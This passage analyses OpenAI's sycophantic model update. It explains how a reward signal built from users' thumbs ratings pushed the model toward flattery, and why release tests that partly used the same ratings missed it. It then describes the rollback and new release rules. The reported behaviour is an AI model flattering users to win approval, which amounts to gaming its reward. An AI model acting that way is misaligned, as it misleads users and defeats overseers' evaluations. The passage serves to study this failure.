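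OpenAI's update also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals, and this complicates the explanation. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. It established that the model became more flattering, that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, and that the company's tests had not stopped the release. OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal. It considers it likely that the thumbs data made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory increase flattery in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or describes retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have been the most direct test of that data's effect.

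Users who give a thumbs up or down are rating answers to their own questions, so an agreeable answer flatters the person rating it. Paid comparisons can avoid this weakness. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because no test used to approve releases measured it, and the experts who tried the model were not asked to look for it. Some of those experts did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, gave generally good results, and a small group of users who were given the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results.

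That last test could not have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training reward. In the terms of the overoptimisation experiments, OpenAI was measuring success with part of the learned reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on such a test.

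Restoring the old model removed the immediate problem. OpenAI also said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is its testers' impressions and the trial with users has gone well. Under that rule, the testers' doubts in April could have been enough to stop the update.
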